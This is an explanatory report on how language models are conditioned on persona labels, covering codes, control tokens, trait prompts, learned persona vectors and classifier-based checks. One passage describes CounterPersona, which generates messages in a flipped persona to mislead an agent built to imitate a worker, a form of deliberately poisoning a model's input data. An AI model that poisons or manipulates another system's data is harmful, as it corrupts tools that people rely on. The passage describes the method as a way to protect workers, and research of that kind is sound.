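# Conditioning a language model on a persona label: codes, persona vectors and classifier checks

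## Persona labels, text generators and classifiers: the basic terms

Persona conditioning controls the personality or style of machine-generated text. The generator receives the text it has to continue or answer, along with a persona label that specifies the personality or style to write in. The label may be a word such as "skeptical", a list of zeros and ones, or a vector (a list of real numbers) that represents a character or a particular person. Researchers were adding such labels to small dialogue generators by 2016. The large language models behind today's chat assistants also accept them, and at least one developer lets users choose some of them from a menu.

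ChatGPT has such a menu. OpenAI's help page for it lists a Default style and six preset personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The page also shows sample answers to the same questions in every style. The Efficient answer on whether ants farm fungi is four plain sentences of biology, while the Cynical one covers similar ground and ends with a joke about people who cannot keep a houseplant alive. The columnist Komando (2026) listed the same six presets on October 20, 2026, in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*.

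According to OpenAI, the preset does not set the tone of an email draft, résumé or code that the user requests, and a saved memory or custom instruction can override it. The preset may consist only of text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes part of the instruction for a retired preset, Nerdy, which began "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". This text was a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's messages.

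Any label of this kind raises two questions. Does it reach the output, and how would one know?

### One word at a time

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given the words so far: p(word | earlier words). (Actual systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A generator draws a word from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The probability of a complete text is therefore a product with one factor per word:

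p(text) = p(word 1) × p(word 2 | word 1) × p(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

Conditioning on a persona makes each word's probability depend on the persona label as well as the earlier words, written p(word | earlier words, label). *My Way of Telling a Story* (Prabhumoye, Chandu and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas with and without the label for a program that tells stories about photographs. In the unlabelled generator, each word depends on the earlier words and on features of the pictures. The labelled generator adds a code for the persona to these inputs.

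A generator without a label still has personas in it, in a sense. Its training text came from many people, and its prediction amounts to a weighted average over them:

p(word | earlier words) = Σ p(persona | earlier words) × p(word | earlier words, persona)

where the sum runs over all personas. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, show what this can lead to. Their example is a generator that had learned from 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. It gave its home as Los Angeles in one answer and Madrid in the next, and its age as 16 and then as 18. Each answer is plausible for somebody, and a label should settle which somebody.

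How much the label must shift the word probabilities to change the text depends on the starting probabilities. The network computes a score for every word in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the label "skeptical" raises the score of "doubt" by 1 and leaves the score of "love" unchanged. The odds of "doubt" against "love" grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. That is a large shift if the two words started equally likely, but it has little effect if "love" was a thousand times more likely. A generator that always picks the most probable word may produce the same sentence with and without the label, even though the label has changed the probabilities.

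### Inside the network

Networks calculate with numbers, so a generator first replaces each word with a word vector, which is a list of numbers (256 in the unlabelled story generator). Training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the network, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

The dialogue generator of Li and colleagues and the story generator of Prabhumoye and colleagues were both LSTMs, short for long short-term memory networks. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a vector that summarizes the text so far. Three gates, which are lists of values between 0 and 1, regulate what it keeps:

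cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · lₜ  and  hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

Here c is the network's memory, l is the new content from the current word, and h is the hidden state. The gate f sets how much old memory the network keeps, i sets how much new content it adds, and o sets how much of the result it passes to the hidden state. In the dialogue generator, one LSTM, the encoder, turns the incoming message into a vector. A second LSTM, the decoder, starts from that vector and produces the reply. Its hidden state at each step determines the scores for the next word. In the story generator, the encoder takes photographs instead of a message.

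A transformer, the design of practically all current large language models, keeps a vector for every position in the text and revises these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, in which the network computes, for every position, how strongly each earlier position should count, and then mixes in information from those positions in these proportions. A small network afterwards processes each position by itself. Both steps add their result to the vector that was already there:

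vector after the layer = vector before it + attention result + small network's result

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model computes the scores for the next word from the stream at the last position, after the last layer. Each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so a persona signal that enters at an early layer stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The place where the signal enters, called its insertion point, may be the word vectors, the attention step or the stream itself.

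### What counts as a persona

Li and colleagues define a persona as "the character that an artificial agent, as actor, plays or performs", and they include background facts, language and ways of interacting in it. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates two lines of research that use the word: role-playing, where the model takes on an assigned persona, and personalization, where it adapts to its user's persona. The labels in this report belong mainly to role-playing, because they set whom the text should sound like, regardless of who reads it.

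The simplest persona is a character adjective. *Image-Chat* (Shuster, Humeau and colleagues, 2018) uses 215 of them, including "sweet", "old-fashioned", "skeptical" and "fickle". The set comes from *Engaging Image Captioning Via Personality* (2018) and is a subset of a list of 638 traits. Such adjectives are easy to ask for, but they overlap a good deal, and no theory determines how many there should be.

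Psychologists offer more orderly schemes. The Big Five model places a person on five scales. *PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) describes them as openness (appreciation for art and intellectual stimuli), conscientiousness (orderliness and self-discipline), extraversion (outgoingness), agreeableness (care for social harmony) and neuroticism (a tendency to experience distress). A Big Five profile is five numbers, usually from a questionnaire. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, or MBTI, sorts people into 16 types by four either-or choices: introversion or extraversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. INTP, for example, is the introverted, intuitive, thinking, perceiving type.

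Most personality psychologists reject the MBTI, mainly for its low validity, as Gjurković and colleagues point out. But a persona label only has to correlate with some difference in how people write, which is a lower standard than a psychological diagnosis has to meet. The MBTI also overlaps with the Big Five. Among 393 Reddit users with both kinds of label, MBTI introversion correlated negatively with Big Five extraversion (−0.75), as did the thinking preference with agreeableness (−0.55). Classifiers trained on the writing of other users with MBTI labels predicted the full four-letter type correctly for 45% of the people who had both labels. Guessing INTP for everyone would be right for roughly a quarter of the MBTI users in the collection if the four letters were independent, so the writing does contain some information about type.

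A persona can also be one particular person. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) argue for this finer grain because a trait scheme treats two people who are both high on extraversion identically, and a written profile conveys only what its author thought to include. Their method represents each person by a vector computed from that person's own posts. A user can't type such a label from memory, as they could type "skeptical", and instead needs samples of the person's writing.

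### Where the labels come from

To train or test a persona generator, researchers need text whose persona is already on record. Five collections supply much of it.

| Collection | Text | Persona label | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-Chat | 401,000 utterances by crowdworkers about photographs | One of 215 adjectives | A role given to the writer |
| PANDORA | 17.6 million Reddit comments by 10,288 users | Big Five scores (1,608 users), MBTI type (9,084 users) | Test results and types that users posted |
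| Essays | Writing by 2,081 people | Big Five, each trait high or low | Questionnaire |
| Kaggle MBTI | Forum posts by 8,608 people | MBTI type | Self-report |
| Big5-Chat | 100,000 machine-generated dialogues | Big Five levels | Levels set for the generator |

For Image-Chat, Shuster and colleagues gave each of two crowdworkers a random trait before they wrote anything, then asked them to talk about a photograph in that role and be engaging. Other annotators checked a subset of the utterances and found that 83.1% clearly fit the assigned trait. The researchers had not expected 100%, since not every remark in a conversation shows the speaker's character.

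These labels help predict what people write. The team had a model choose from 100 candidate replies, only one of which a person had really written in that conversation. Given only the trait, the model picked the real reply 16.9% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. Adding the trait to the photograph and the earlier dialogue raised the figure from 36.5% to 50.3%. However, people who play "skeptical" for a few lines probably exaggerate the trait compared with skeptical people in ordinary life, and a generator trained on those lines will learn the acted version.

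In PANDORA, by contrast, users wrote for their own purposes, and Gjurković and colleagues attached the labels afterwards. MBTI types were easy to collect because users put them in their flairs, the short self-descriptions that Reddit shows beside a name. Users gave their Big Five scores in comments, as percentages, percentiles or phrases like "rock-bottom", and the scores came from many different tests. The team extracted these scores partly by program and partly by hand, and converted them to percentiles. They excluded scores from services that guess personality from a person's writing. A classifier trained on those scores would only have imitated an earlier classifier.

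*A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) adds that anonymous Reddit users may have little motive to misrepresent themselves, but that the extraction missed everyone who posted a screenshot of their result. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) uses the collection to study how different groups take part in online discussion.

The Essays and Kaggle collections are smaller and simpler. Cho and Cheong, who use both, describe Essays as having one long document per person and high-or-low labels from a questionnaire. According to Baselight's description, the Kaggle data contain each person's four-letter type and last 50 posts on the PersonalityCafe forum. Neither this forum nor Reddit is representative of the general population. Three types (INFP, INFJ and INTP) make up 53% of the people in the Kaggle data, and introverts outnumber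 extraverts by 7,134 to 1,920 in PANDORA. A classifier could therefore reach 79% accuracy on PANDORA by labeling every user an introvert.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) built the dialogues in *BIG5-CHAT* to teach models how people express the Big Five traits in language. A text generator produced the dialogues under set trait levels, so the labels are accurate only to the extent that the generator expressed those levels correctly.

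### Whether the label reached the text

A label reaches the output if p(text | label) differs from one label to another. To check this, researchers usually run the inference backwards with a persona classifier, a separate model that takes a text and estimates which persona it expresses, p(label | text). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(label | text) = p(text | label) × p(label) / p(text)

If the label has no effect on the generator's output, then p(text | label) equals p(text), and by Bayes' rule p(label | text) equals p(label). No classifier could then identify the requested persona better than by guessing from how often each persona was requested. The usual score is target accuracy, the share of generated texts that the classifier assigns to the requested persona.

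Researchers compare that score with an unconditioned baseline, which is the same generator run with no label, because the generator will write cheerful sentences about photographs of a birthday party whether or not anyone asked for a cheerful narrator. Cho and Cheong add a wrong-person control, in which they give the model the vector of another randomly chosen person and measure how far the score falls.

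OpenAI's retired Nerdy preset shows why even the baseline should be checked. The preset accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Some of that gap may reflect who chose the preset and what they liked to talk about, so OpenAI also compared answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the training signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them.

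The habit then spread to training samples without the Nerdy prompt, where creature words increased by nearly the same proportion as in samples with it. Checking only the ratio of creature-word rates in labelled and unlabelled text would have shown almost no change, because the baseline rose too. OpenAI withdrew the preset in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never offered it, still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than its predecessor.

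## Labels as binary codes, tokens and words

The simplest way to give a network a persona label is a one-hot code, a list with one position per persona, containing a 1 for the requested persona and 0s elsewhere. With three personas, the code for the second is (0, 1, 0). A label can also turn on several traits at once, be an artificial word placed before the text, or consist of ordinary words and numbers in a prompt.

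### What a one-hot code adds

A common way to use the code is to join it to the end of a feature vector z, such as the hidden state of an LSTM, and pass the longer vector through a linear layer. This layer multiplies its input by a matrix of trained weights, W. Some columns of W meet the features and the rest meet the code, so the product splits into two parts:

W[z; p] = W_z z + W_p p

To multiply a matrix by a list, one multiplies each column by the matching entry of the list and adds up the results. For the second of three personas this gives

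W_p p = 0 × column 1 + 1 × column 2 + 0 × column 3 = column 2

Persona i therefore adds column i of W_p to the layer's output. Training adjusts that column along with all the other weights, so a one-hot code selects a learned vector. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), an article on ways of conditioning neural networks, gives the general rule that joining a label to the input of a linear layer is equivalent to adding a bias vector that depends only on the label.

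If a vocabulary has two words whose scores without a persona are (1, 0), the softmax function gives the first word a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73. Adding a persona column of (−1, +1) changes the scores to (0, 1) and lowers the first word's probability to 0.27. Only the difference between the column's two entries affects the probabilities, so a column of (+1, +1) would leave the first word's probability at 0.73.

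In this example the layer produces the word scores directly, so the persona shifts each word's score by the same amount in every sentence. A "cynical" column could make "allegedly" more likely everywhere, but not only after a politician's name. If the code enters earlier, for instance at the gates of an LSTM, the shift passes through further non-linear steps, so its effect on the words can vary with context. A network can also multiply features by persona-dependent factors instead of adding to them, or do both. A factor of zero switches a feature off for that persona. *Feature-wise transformations* also warns against supplying the label only at the bottom of a deep network, which may have to carry it unaltered through many layers before using it.

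Because of this equivalence, a comparison between codes and vectors, such as the one Prabhumoye and colleagues made with stories, can test fewer differences. A generator with an explicit persona vector stores a short list of numbers v for each persona and multiplies it by a matrix U that all personas share, so persona i adds U vᵢ. With 10,000 personas and a layer of 1,000 outputs, a one-hot code needs 10 million weights, while persona vectors of 100 numbers need 1 million, plus 100,000 for U. This restricts every persona's shift to a mixture of the same 100 directions, but text from one persona can improve the directions that the others use. With only five personas there are few weights to save, and the restriction disappears once v has at least as many numbers as there are personas.

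The columns of W_p normally start as small random numbers, while v can start from the word vector for "skeptical" or from a vector that another model computed from someone's posts, which adds information from outside the training labels. One-hot codes contain no such information. Any two of them are equally far apart, so "sweet" is no closer to "kind" than to "cruel" until training has moved the columns. A persona that never occurred in training has no useful column.

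### Several traits at once

Five traits that can each be low (0) or high (1) make 2⁵ = 32 profiles. A one-hot code has one position per profile, so the network learns 32 vectors. A binary trait code has one position per trait, so the network learns five vectors. If the traits are ordered openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the code for a profile high in only openness and extraversion is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and the network adds the vectors for those two traits.

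The trait code makes better use of the data. If 32,000 training texts are spread evenly over the profiles, each one-hot column is trained on only 1,000 of them, while each trait is high in 16,000. The trait code also covers combinations that never occurred in training, because the network can add up columns it has learned separately.

This addition is also its weakness. Within the linear layer, extraversion makes the same difference whether the speaker is agreeable or disagreeable:

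shift(both high) − shift(only agreeable high) = shift(only extraverted high) − shift(neither high)

The effects of traits on how people write may not simply add up. A hostile extravert may call a stranger "pal" in a way that neither friendly extraverts nor hostile introverts do, and a sum of two columns can't express this exception. Later non-linear layers can, if the training texts include enough hostile extraverts. Researchers could also add a position to the code for every pair of traits, set to 1 only if both are high, which adds ten columns. Doing the same for triples, quadruples and the full set of five brings the total to 31 columns. Together with the layer's constant bias, these can express exactly what the 32 one-hot columns can, but they also need as much data.

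A binary trait code has no intermediate levels. Someone just above the dividing line gets the same 1 as someone near the top of the scale. If the user enters 0.5 for extraversion, the layer adds half of that trait's column of weights, but a network trained only on zeros and ones won't necessarily produce moderately extraverted text. Because 0 means "low", there is also no code for a trait the user doesn't care about.

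### One personality token or 36 style settings

A control token is an extra vocabulary entry that serves as a label. Looking up its word vector in a table is the same as multiplying a one-hot code by a matrix, so the vector is again a learned column. But this vector has its own position in the input instead of being added to the features, and attention determines how much of the label to mix in at each output step.

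*Controlling Personality-Based Stylistic Variation with Neural Natural Language Generators* (Oraby, Reed and colleagues, 2018) tests such a token in an LSTM that describes restaurants. The generator receives up to eight facts, such as name, price and type of food, and must express all of them. An older program called PERSONAGE generated the 88,855 training descriptions, divided equally among five styles: agreeable, disagreeable, conscientious, unconscientious and extravert. PERSONAGE produces each style through settings for particular constructions; the disagreeable settings, for instance, tend to produce short sentences and the word "damn". Because a program generated the texts, the researchers knew the facts and style behind each one.

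They compared a generator with no label, one with a single personality token, and one with a binary code of 36 style settings. The binary code is like the trait code above, but its positions stand for constructions like "you know" instead of personality traits. The token restored much of the variety that the unlabelled generator had lost, but it made the descriptions less accurate. In the disagreeable style, the generator with the token left out an average of 0.87 facts per description, compared with 0.01 for the one with no label and 0.14 for the one with the binary code.

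Crowdworkers also rated the personality expressed in texts from the 36-setting generator. A majority recognized the intended style in 97% of the conscientious descriptions and 80% of the extravert ones, but in only 17% of the unconscientious ones. PERSONAGE's own unconscientious texts reached 70%, so the low score is mostly due to the neural generator.

However, the 36 settings had an unfair advantage because they described the reference text to which the researchers compared the output, and so indicated which constructions it was likely to contain. They also entered the network by a different route from the token. Harrison, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG*, separated these two differences by supplying either the personality alone or the personality with the 36 settings, each by three routes: as tokens in the input, as an addition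 to every fact's vector, or as an extra input to the decoder at every word.

| Label | BLEU, 2018 | Marker correlation, 2018 | BLEU, 2019 | Marker correlation, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 0.08 | 38.5 | 0.14 |
| Personality only | 34.6 | 0.48 | 48.1–49.1 | 0.50–0.51 |
| 36 style settings | 37.7 | 0.55 | 52.3–56.0 | 0.93–0.94 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the reference text. The marker correlation measures how closely the output matches the reference texts in its use of expressions like "you know" and "damn". The ranges for 2019 cover the three routes. The route changed the marker correlation by at most 0.01, while the 36 settings nearly doubled it, so on this task the detail in the label mattered far more than the route. The unlabelled generator of 2019 also had a higher BLEU score than the best labelled one of 2018, which Harrison and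 colleagues attribute to a different attention mechanism and other technical choices. Differences in score between separately built generators are therefore weak evidence about the effect of their labels.

In *Neural MultiVoice Models for Expressing Novel Personalities in Dialog*, Oraby, Reed and colleagues (2018) trained a generator on texts with one personality token each, then tested it on unseen combinations of two, using all eight pairings that were not direct opposites. In six of the eight, it omitted more facts than in either style alone. For disagreeable and extravert together, it omitted 1.20 facts, compared with 0.87 and 0.74 for the single styles. Invented facts, however, became rarer in most pairings.

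An even mixture of two unrelated styles of similar strength should correlate at about 0.7 with each, but these two combinations did not. In its use of expressions like "you know", the disagreeable extravert correlated at 0.12 with the disagreeable style and at −0.03 with the extravert one. Part of this gap reflects imperfect imitation, since even the single tokens reached only 0.31 and 0.57. The combination of agreeable and conscientious was mostly conscientious (0.74, against 0.11 for agreeable). The researchers call the results novel personalities, but for a user who asked for a specific combination, they are closer to a failure of control. The experiment does not show how well a trait code would have handled the same pairs, because tokens affect the output through attention and do not add up as the columns of a trait code do.

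### Control codes in a large model

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) applied the control token to a transformer with 1.63 billion parameters, which was very large for its time. The researchers trained the model at the software company Salesforce on 140 GB of text. They split the text into sequences and began each one with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or Horror (a Reddit forum for scary stories). The model learned to predict each word from the code and the earlier words. Labeling took almost no work because the researchers knew where every text came from. However, the labels describe how a community writes rather than an individual's character.

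The published samples differ greatly from one code to another. After the opening words "A knife", the Horror code produced a scream and a weeping spider, while the Reviews code produced a customer satisfied with how well the knife cuts. Users can combine codes. Reviews followed by a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and Reviews followed by a rating of 1.0 produced complaints about a flimsy phone case. Web addresses also worked as labels, because many training texts began with one. An invented news address about a US president meeting the British prime minister produced a story about Bush, Obama or Trump, depending on whether the year in the address was 2007, 2014 or 2018. The model also continued a prompt that mixed the diet forum's code with an English–German translation format, a combination absent from its training data.

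These samples were selected, and no success rate is given for them. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) reports success rates for CTRL, which it used as a baseline for its own method. Human annotators judged 50.0% of CTRL's texts to be on the requested topic, compared with 11.1% for GPT-2, an OpenAI model without control codes. For positive or negative sentiment, the figures were 76.7% and 19.3%. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews gave higher figures of 96.6% and 52.2%.

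GPT-2's 52.2% is about chance if the classifier has to call every text positive or negative, whereas people could answer "neither". CTRL was also trained on Amazon reviews, and text like that may be easy for a classifier trained on reviews to sort. GPT-2 is a weak baseline because it differs from CTRL in size and training data as well as in lacking codes. The figures support a strong effect of the codes but don't measure it exactly.

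Keskar and colleagues also used CTRL to infer the likely source of a text. They applied Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities for all sources and ranked the codes by how likely each made the text. For "Global warming is a lie.", the top-ranked code was for a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. Without the full stop, the top-ranked code was for a forum for simple explanations. A generator can thus serve as its own persona classifier, but a small change in punctuation may change the result.

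The main limitation of control codes is that developers have to choose them before training. Adding a new code requires a new vector and training the model on text paired with that code.

### Words and numbers in a prompt

Ordinary words avoid this limitation. A large language model's training data already contains many sentences with the word "skeptical", so a user can put the word in a prompt without training anything. Adding numbers could restore the intermediate levels that binary codes lack. Cho and Cheong (2025) tested this in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*. Their prompt, Big5-Scaler, defines each Big Five trait, describes the behavior that goes with it and gives it a value on a scale up to 10, 25, 50 or 100. One version describes only the five traits, a second describes six narrower facets of each, and a third does both.

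Cho and Cheong began with Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and set one trait at a time to 100 out of 100. The model then answered a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. With the short version of the prompt, extraversion rose from 3.89 without a persona to 4.37, and conscientiousness from 3.61 to 4.19. Neuroticism fell from 3.01 to 2.73, although the prompt asked for the maximum. They suspect that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because in their next test neuroticism closely followed the requested value in three newer models.

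In that test they raised one trait in steps of ten, held the others at 50, and had the models fill in two standard questionnaires. The correlation between the requested value and the measured score was mostly above 0.85. For Microsoft's Phi4-14B, it was between 0.91 and 0.99 with the short prompt. Results for Meta's LLaMA3-8B were erratic. For openness with the same prompt, the correlation was 0.49 on one questionnaire and −0.24 on the other. A high correlation does not show that the effect is large. A score that rose evenly from 3.0 to 3.1 as the requested value went from 0 to 90 would have a correlation of 1.

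The effect was much weaker in conversation. Cho and Cheong gave pairs of simulated speakers random trait values, let them talk for 20 turns, and asked three other language models which speaker showed more of a given trait, or whether they were equal. The evaluators' accuracy ranged from 35.4% to 47.4%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Some pairs had similar values and were hard to tell apart, which limited the possible accuracy, but the gap from the questionnaire results is still notable. On a questionnaire, a model whose prompt describes it as outgoing can agree that it is outgoing by repeating the prompt, which is easier than writing like an extravert.

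Seventeen graduate students then took a personality test, and the researchers put the students' scores into prompts. The models' own test results differed from the students' scores by about 1.8 points (root mean squared error), compared with about 2.0 for random trait values. Finer scales did not help. In most settings the 10-point scale reproduced the requested values best, and for two of the three models the short prompt worked better than the longer ones. The number therefore does adjust the trait in some models, but only coarsely.

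Words can also express a binary code. *CounterPersona* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2027) uses 16 binary dimensions: ten aspects of the Big Five and six communication styles. Each value has a fixed description. For example, politeness is "blunt, confrontational" at 0 and "courteous, respectful" at 1. The code allows 65,536 profiles, none of which requires training a column.

The method is meant to protect a worker whose employer might have a language model condense the worker's old emails into instructions for an agent that imitates the worker. The worker can't withdraw those emails but can add new ones. A language model infers the worker's 16 values, and the method flips all of them and generates messages in the opposite persona to mislead the imitation. Because some values are hard to show together, a model first rates all 480 possible pairs for whether a single natural sentence could express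 both. The program then puts up to three compatible values into each sentence. This is a practical way to handle interactions between values, which a plain list of zeros and ones leaves out.

Turning the code into words also adds details the code does not contain. In one published profile, the model expanded the flipped values into a description of a recluse who lives in a dimly lit high-rise apartment and drinks only room-temperature tap water.

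Wang and colleagues measured success by how much the added messages changed the resulting imitation instructions, as rated by three language models from 0 to 100. On a set of ten fictional characters, the flipped code scored 64.2, ordinary added text 23.6, and a direct request to behave unlike the person 19.8. A random 16-value code scored 53.4, so a code that wasn't aimed at the person's opposite still achieved almost three quarters of the flipped code's gain over ordinary text. The ratings measure only how much the instructions changed. A persona classifier would have to check whether the added messages expressed the 16 requested values.

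## Persona vectors: how they are learned and extended to new people

Codes and words express only traits chosen in advance. The numbers in a persona vector come from training or from a calculation on the person's own writing, and most don't correspond to a named trait, so the vector can capture habits that nobody thought to list. Persona vectors are difficult to extend to people who were not in the training data.

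### One vector per speaker

Li and colleagues gave each speaker in their Twitter data a separate vector, which the decoder receives at every word of a reply. If vₛ is the vector of speaker s, the gates and new content of the LSTM are

(iₜ, fₜ, oₜ) = σ(W₁[hₜ₋₁; eₜ; vₛ])  and  lₜ = tanh(W₂[hₜ₋₁; eₜ; vₛ])

Here hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, eₜ is the vector of the current word, W₁ and W₂ are trained weights, and σ maps every value to between 0 and 1. The persona vector stays the same throughout a conversation, but its effect varies because the gates also depend on the words so far.

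The vectors start as random numbers. Training adjusts them along with the rest of the network to make each speaker's real replies more probable, so speakers who write alike end up with similar vectors. This lets the generator answer questions that a speaker's training data doesn't cover. If two speakers both sound British, but only one was ever asked where they live and answered "in the UK", the generator will tend to give the same answer for the other. When Li and colleagues generated replies to "What did you have for dinner?" using ten randomly chosen speaker vectors, three of the replies were "I had spag bol."

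The team trained on data from 74,003 people who had regularly replied to others on Twitter in the first half of 2012, and tested on later conversations by the same people. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of each real word. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 42 words, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 42. The speaker vectors lowered perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2 and raised BLEU from 0.92 to 1.12. With a re-ranking step that penalized bland replies, they raised BLEU from 1.41 to 1.66. The BLEU scores are low because each message had only one reference reply, and most sensible replies share few words with it.

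Li and colleagues also tested whether the vectors eliminated the contradictions about home and age. They wrote 24 pairs of questions with related answers, such as "What country do you live in?" and "What city do you live in?", and had judges compare the answers of 20 speaker vectors with those of the unlabelled generator. Leaving out ties, the judges found the speaker vectors at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7% of cases. Clear wins were rare, at 6.1% for the vectors and 1.6% for the unlabelled generator. One simulated speaker gave consistent answers about living in Jakarta and in Indonesia, but said it came from England and had studied both business and psychology. The vector makes some answers more likely without storing a fixed set of facts.

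People also talk differently to different listeners. A second version of the generator therefore combines the speaker's vector with the addressee's, vₐ, and feeds the result to the decoder in place of vₛ:

V = tanh(A vₛ + B vₐ)

where A and B are trained matrices. Li and colleagues tried it on scripts of *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, with 13 main characters. When Monica asks "Do you love me?", Chandler's generated reply includes "I want to marry you", which is missing when Rachel or Ross asks. But the measured benefit was small. Perplexity fell from 27.3 to 25.4 with the speaker's vector and to 25.0 with both, while BLEU went from 1.60 to 1.82 and then 1.83. Li and colleagues suspect that the scripts, with fewer than 70,000 turns, contain too little evidence about particular pairs.

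### Speakers absent from training

The speaker vectors form a look-up table with one row per person. Someone who was not in the training data has no row, and the generator cannot compute one from a sample of their text. Adding a row of random numbers would give the generator no information about that person.

In *Multi-Task Learning for Speaker-Role Adaptation in Neural Conversation Models*, Luan, Brockett and colleagues (2017) added random rows for 20 new Twitter users, then trained those rows on the users' ordinary posts that weren't replies. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text and then reproduces it. The autoencoder shared its decoder with the dialogue generator, so training it to reproduce a person's posts also changed how the generator replied as that person.

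Perplexity fell from 61.2 to 43.2, and BLEU rose from 1.31 to 2.25. Judges who had read five real tweets by a user tended to attribute the new generator's replies to that user more readily than the baseline's. The gains were largest for users with a distinctive style or role, such as a technical support worker. But the training changed both the decoder and the vectors, so the experiment does not isolate what the vectors contributed. Each user had written at least 9,000 posts, far more than most people could supply.

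### Vectors computed by an encoder

An encoder that turns any person's writing into a vector removes the need for a table. Persona-Plug, or PPlug, from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs*, encodes each of a user's past texts as a vector hₖ and the current request as a vector x. It then computes a weighted average of the past texts:

wₖ = exp(x · hₖ) / Σⱼ exp(x · hⱼ)  and  P = Σₖ wₖ Proj(hₖ)

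Past texts that resemble the request get more weight because their product x · hₖ is large. Proj is a small network that converts the result to the format of the language model's word vectors. The system places P in front of the request as a soft prefix, which the model processes as if it were a word. The language model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change during training.

With an 11-billion-parameter model, PPlug assigned film tags as a particular user would in 55.9% of cases, compared with 43.0% for the best method that put selected past texts in the prompt and 35.9% with no personal information. The benefit was slight for titles of scholarly papers, where the share of matching words (ROUGE-1) was 0.487, compared with 0.478 with no personal information. These tasks measure preferences and task performance more than personality. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that PPlug represents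 whole texts and may miss the terms and phrases a user favors, which matter a lot for a persona. *ComMer* (2025) objects that the system can't compute the vector in advance because the weights depend on the request.

Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, describe a person by how they differ from others. Their method, DEP, takes the vector e of a user's review and subtracts the vectors of m other people's reviews of the same item:

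d = (1/m) Σⱼ (e − eⱼ) = e − average of the others

Reviews of the same novel share its plot and characters, and the subtraction removes much of this common content. It only works if other people have written about the same things. DEP then compresses both e and d with a sparse autoencoder, which keeps most entries of each compressed vector near zero, and gives the results to a frozen model as soft-prefix vectors.

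On book reviews, DEP scored 0.316 on METEOR, a measure of overlap with the user's real review, compared with 0.223 for PPlug and 0.174 without personal information. But DEP's prompt also included the text of past reviews. Without that text, DEP's vectors scored the same as PPlug's on books and slightly higher on films and CDs.

Researchers have also made persona vectors by averaging the outputs of BERT, a pretrained text encoder, and by calculating them from trait scores.

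### A free vector and a frozen model

If a generator with an encoder fails to sound like someone, the vector may be too limited to represent the person, or the encoder may have produced the wrong values. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong separate these explanations by training the vectors directly. In preliminary experiments, they had found that a trained encoder did no better than principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data.

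The idea comes from image generation. *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks* (Bojanowski, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) gave every training image its own vector and adjusted these vectors together with the generator. Vectors learned this way are not limited to the values an encoder can produce. The method reproduced images more accurately than an autoencoder on all five image collections tested. For text, it amounts to the look-up table of Li and colleagues with a much larger generator that stays frozen.

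Cho and Cheong's vector z has 128 numbers. An adapter, a small trained network, expands it into 24 soft-prefix vectors:

prefix = reshape(W₂ GELU(LN(W₁ z)))

W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices, LN rescales its input to a standard average and spread, and GELU is a smooth non-linear function. The reshape step cuts the output into 24 vectors, each the same length as the model's word vectors. These form a prefix to the prompt of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters. The model's weights stay fixed during training. The training procedure calculates how a change in the prefix would alter the probability of a person's real words, and adjusts the adapter and z accordingly.

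The training texts came from the Kaggle, Essays and PANDORA collections, with 8 to 64 passages per person and no personality labels. Training took 17 hours on one graphics processor. Each of the 30,000 steps used two texts from each of 16 people. Training included roughly 9,500 people, so it updated each vector about 50 times on average.

### The four losses

Training minimizes the sum of four losses, which are measures of error:

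L = L_reconstruction + L_margin + L_encoder + 0.01 × L_norm

The reconstruction loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a person's own posts, given that person's vector z. If this is the only loss, the adapter can learn to ignore z and produce one generic prefix that makes the model write like an average forum user. That prefix makes everyone's posts more probable, so the loss falls even though the persona has no effect.

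The margin loss penalizes this shortcut by comparing a person's vector with that of someone else in the same batch:

L_margin = max(0, 0.15 + NLL(post | own vector) − NLL(post | other vector))

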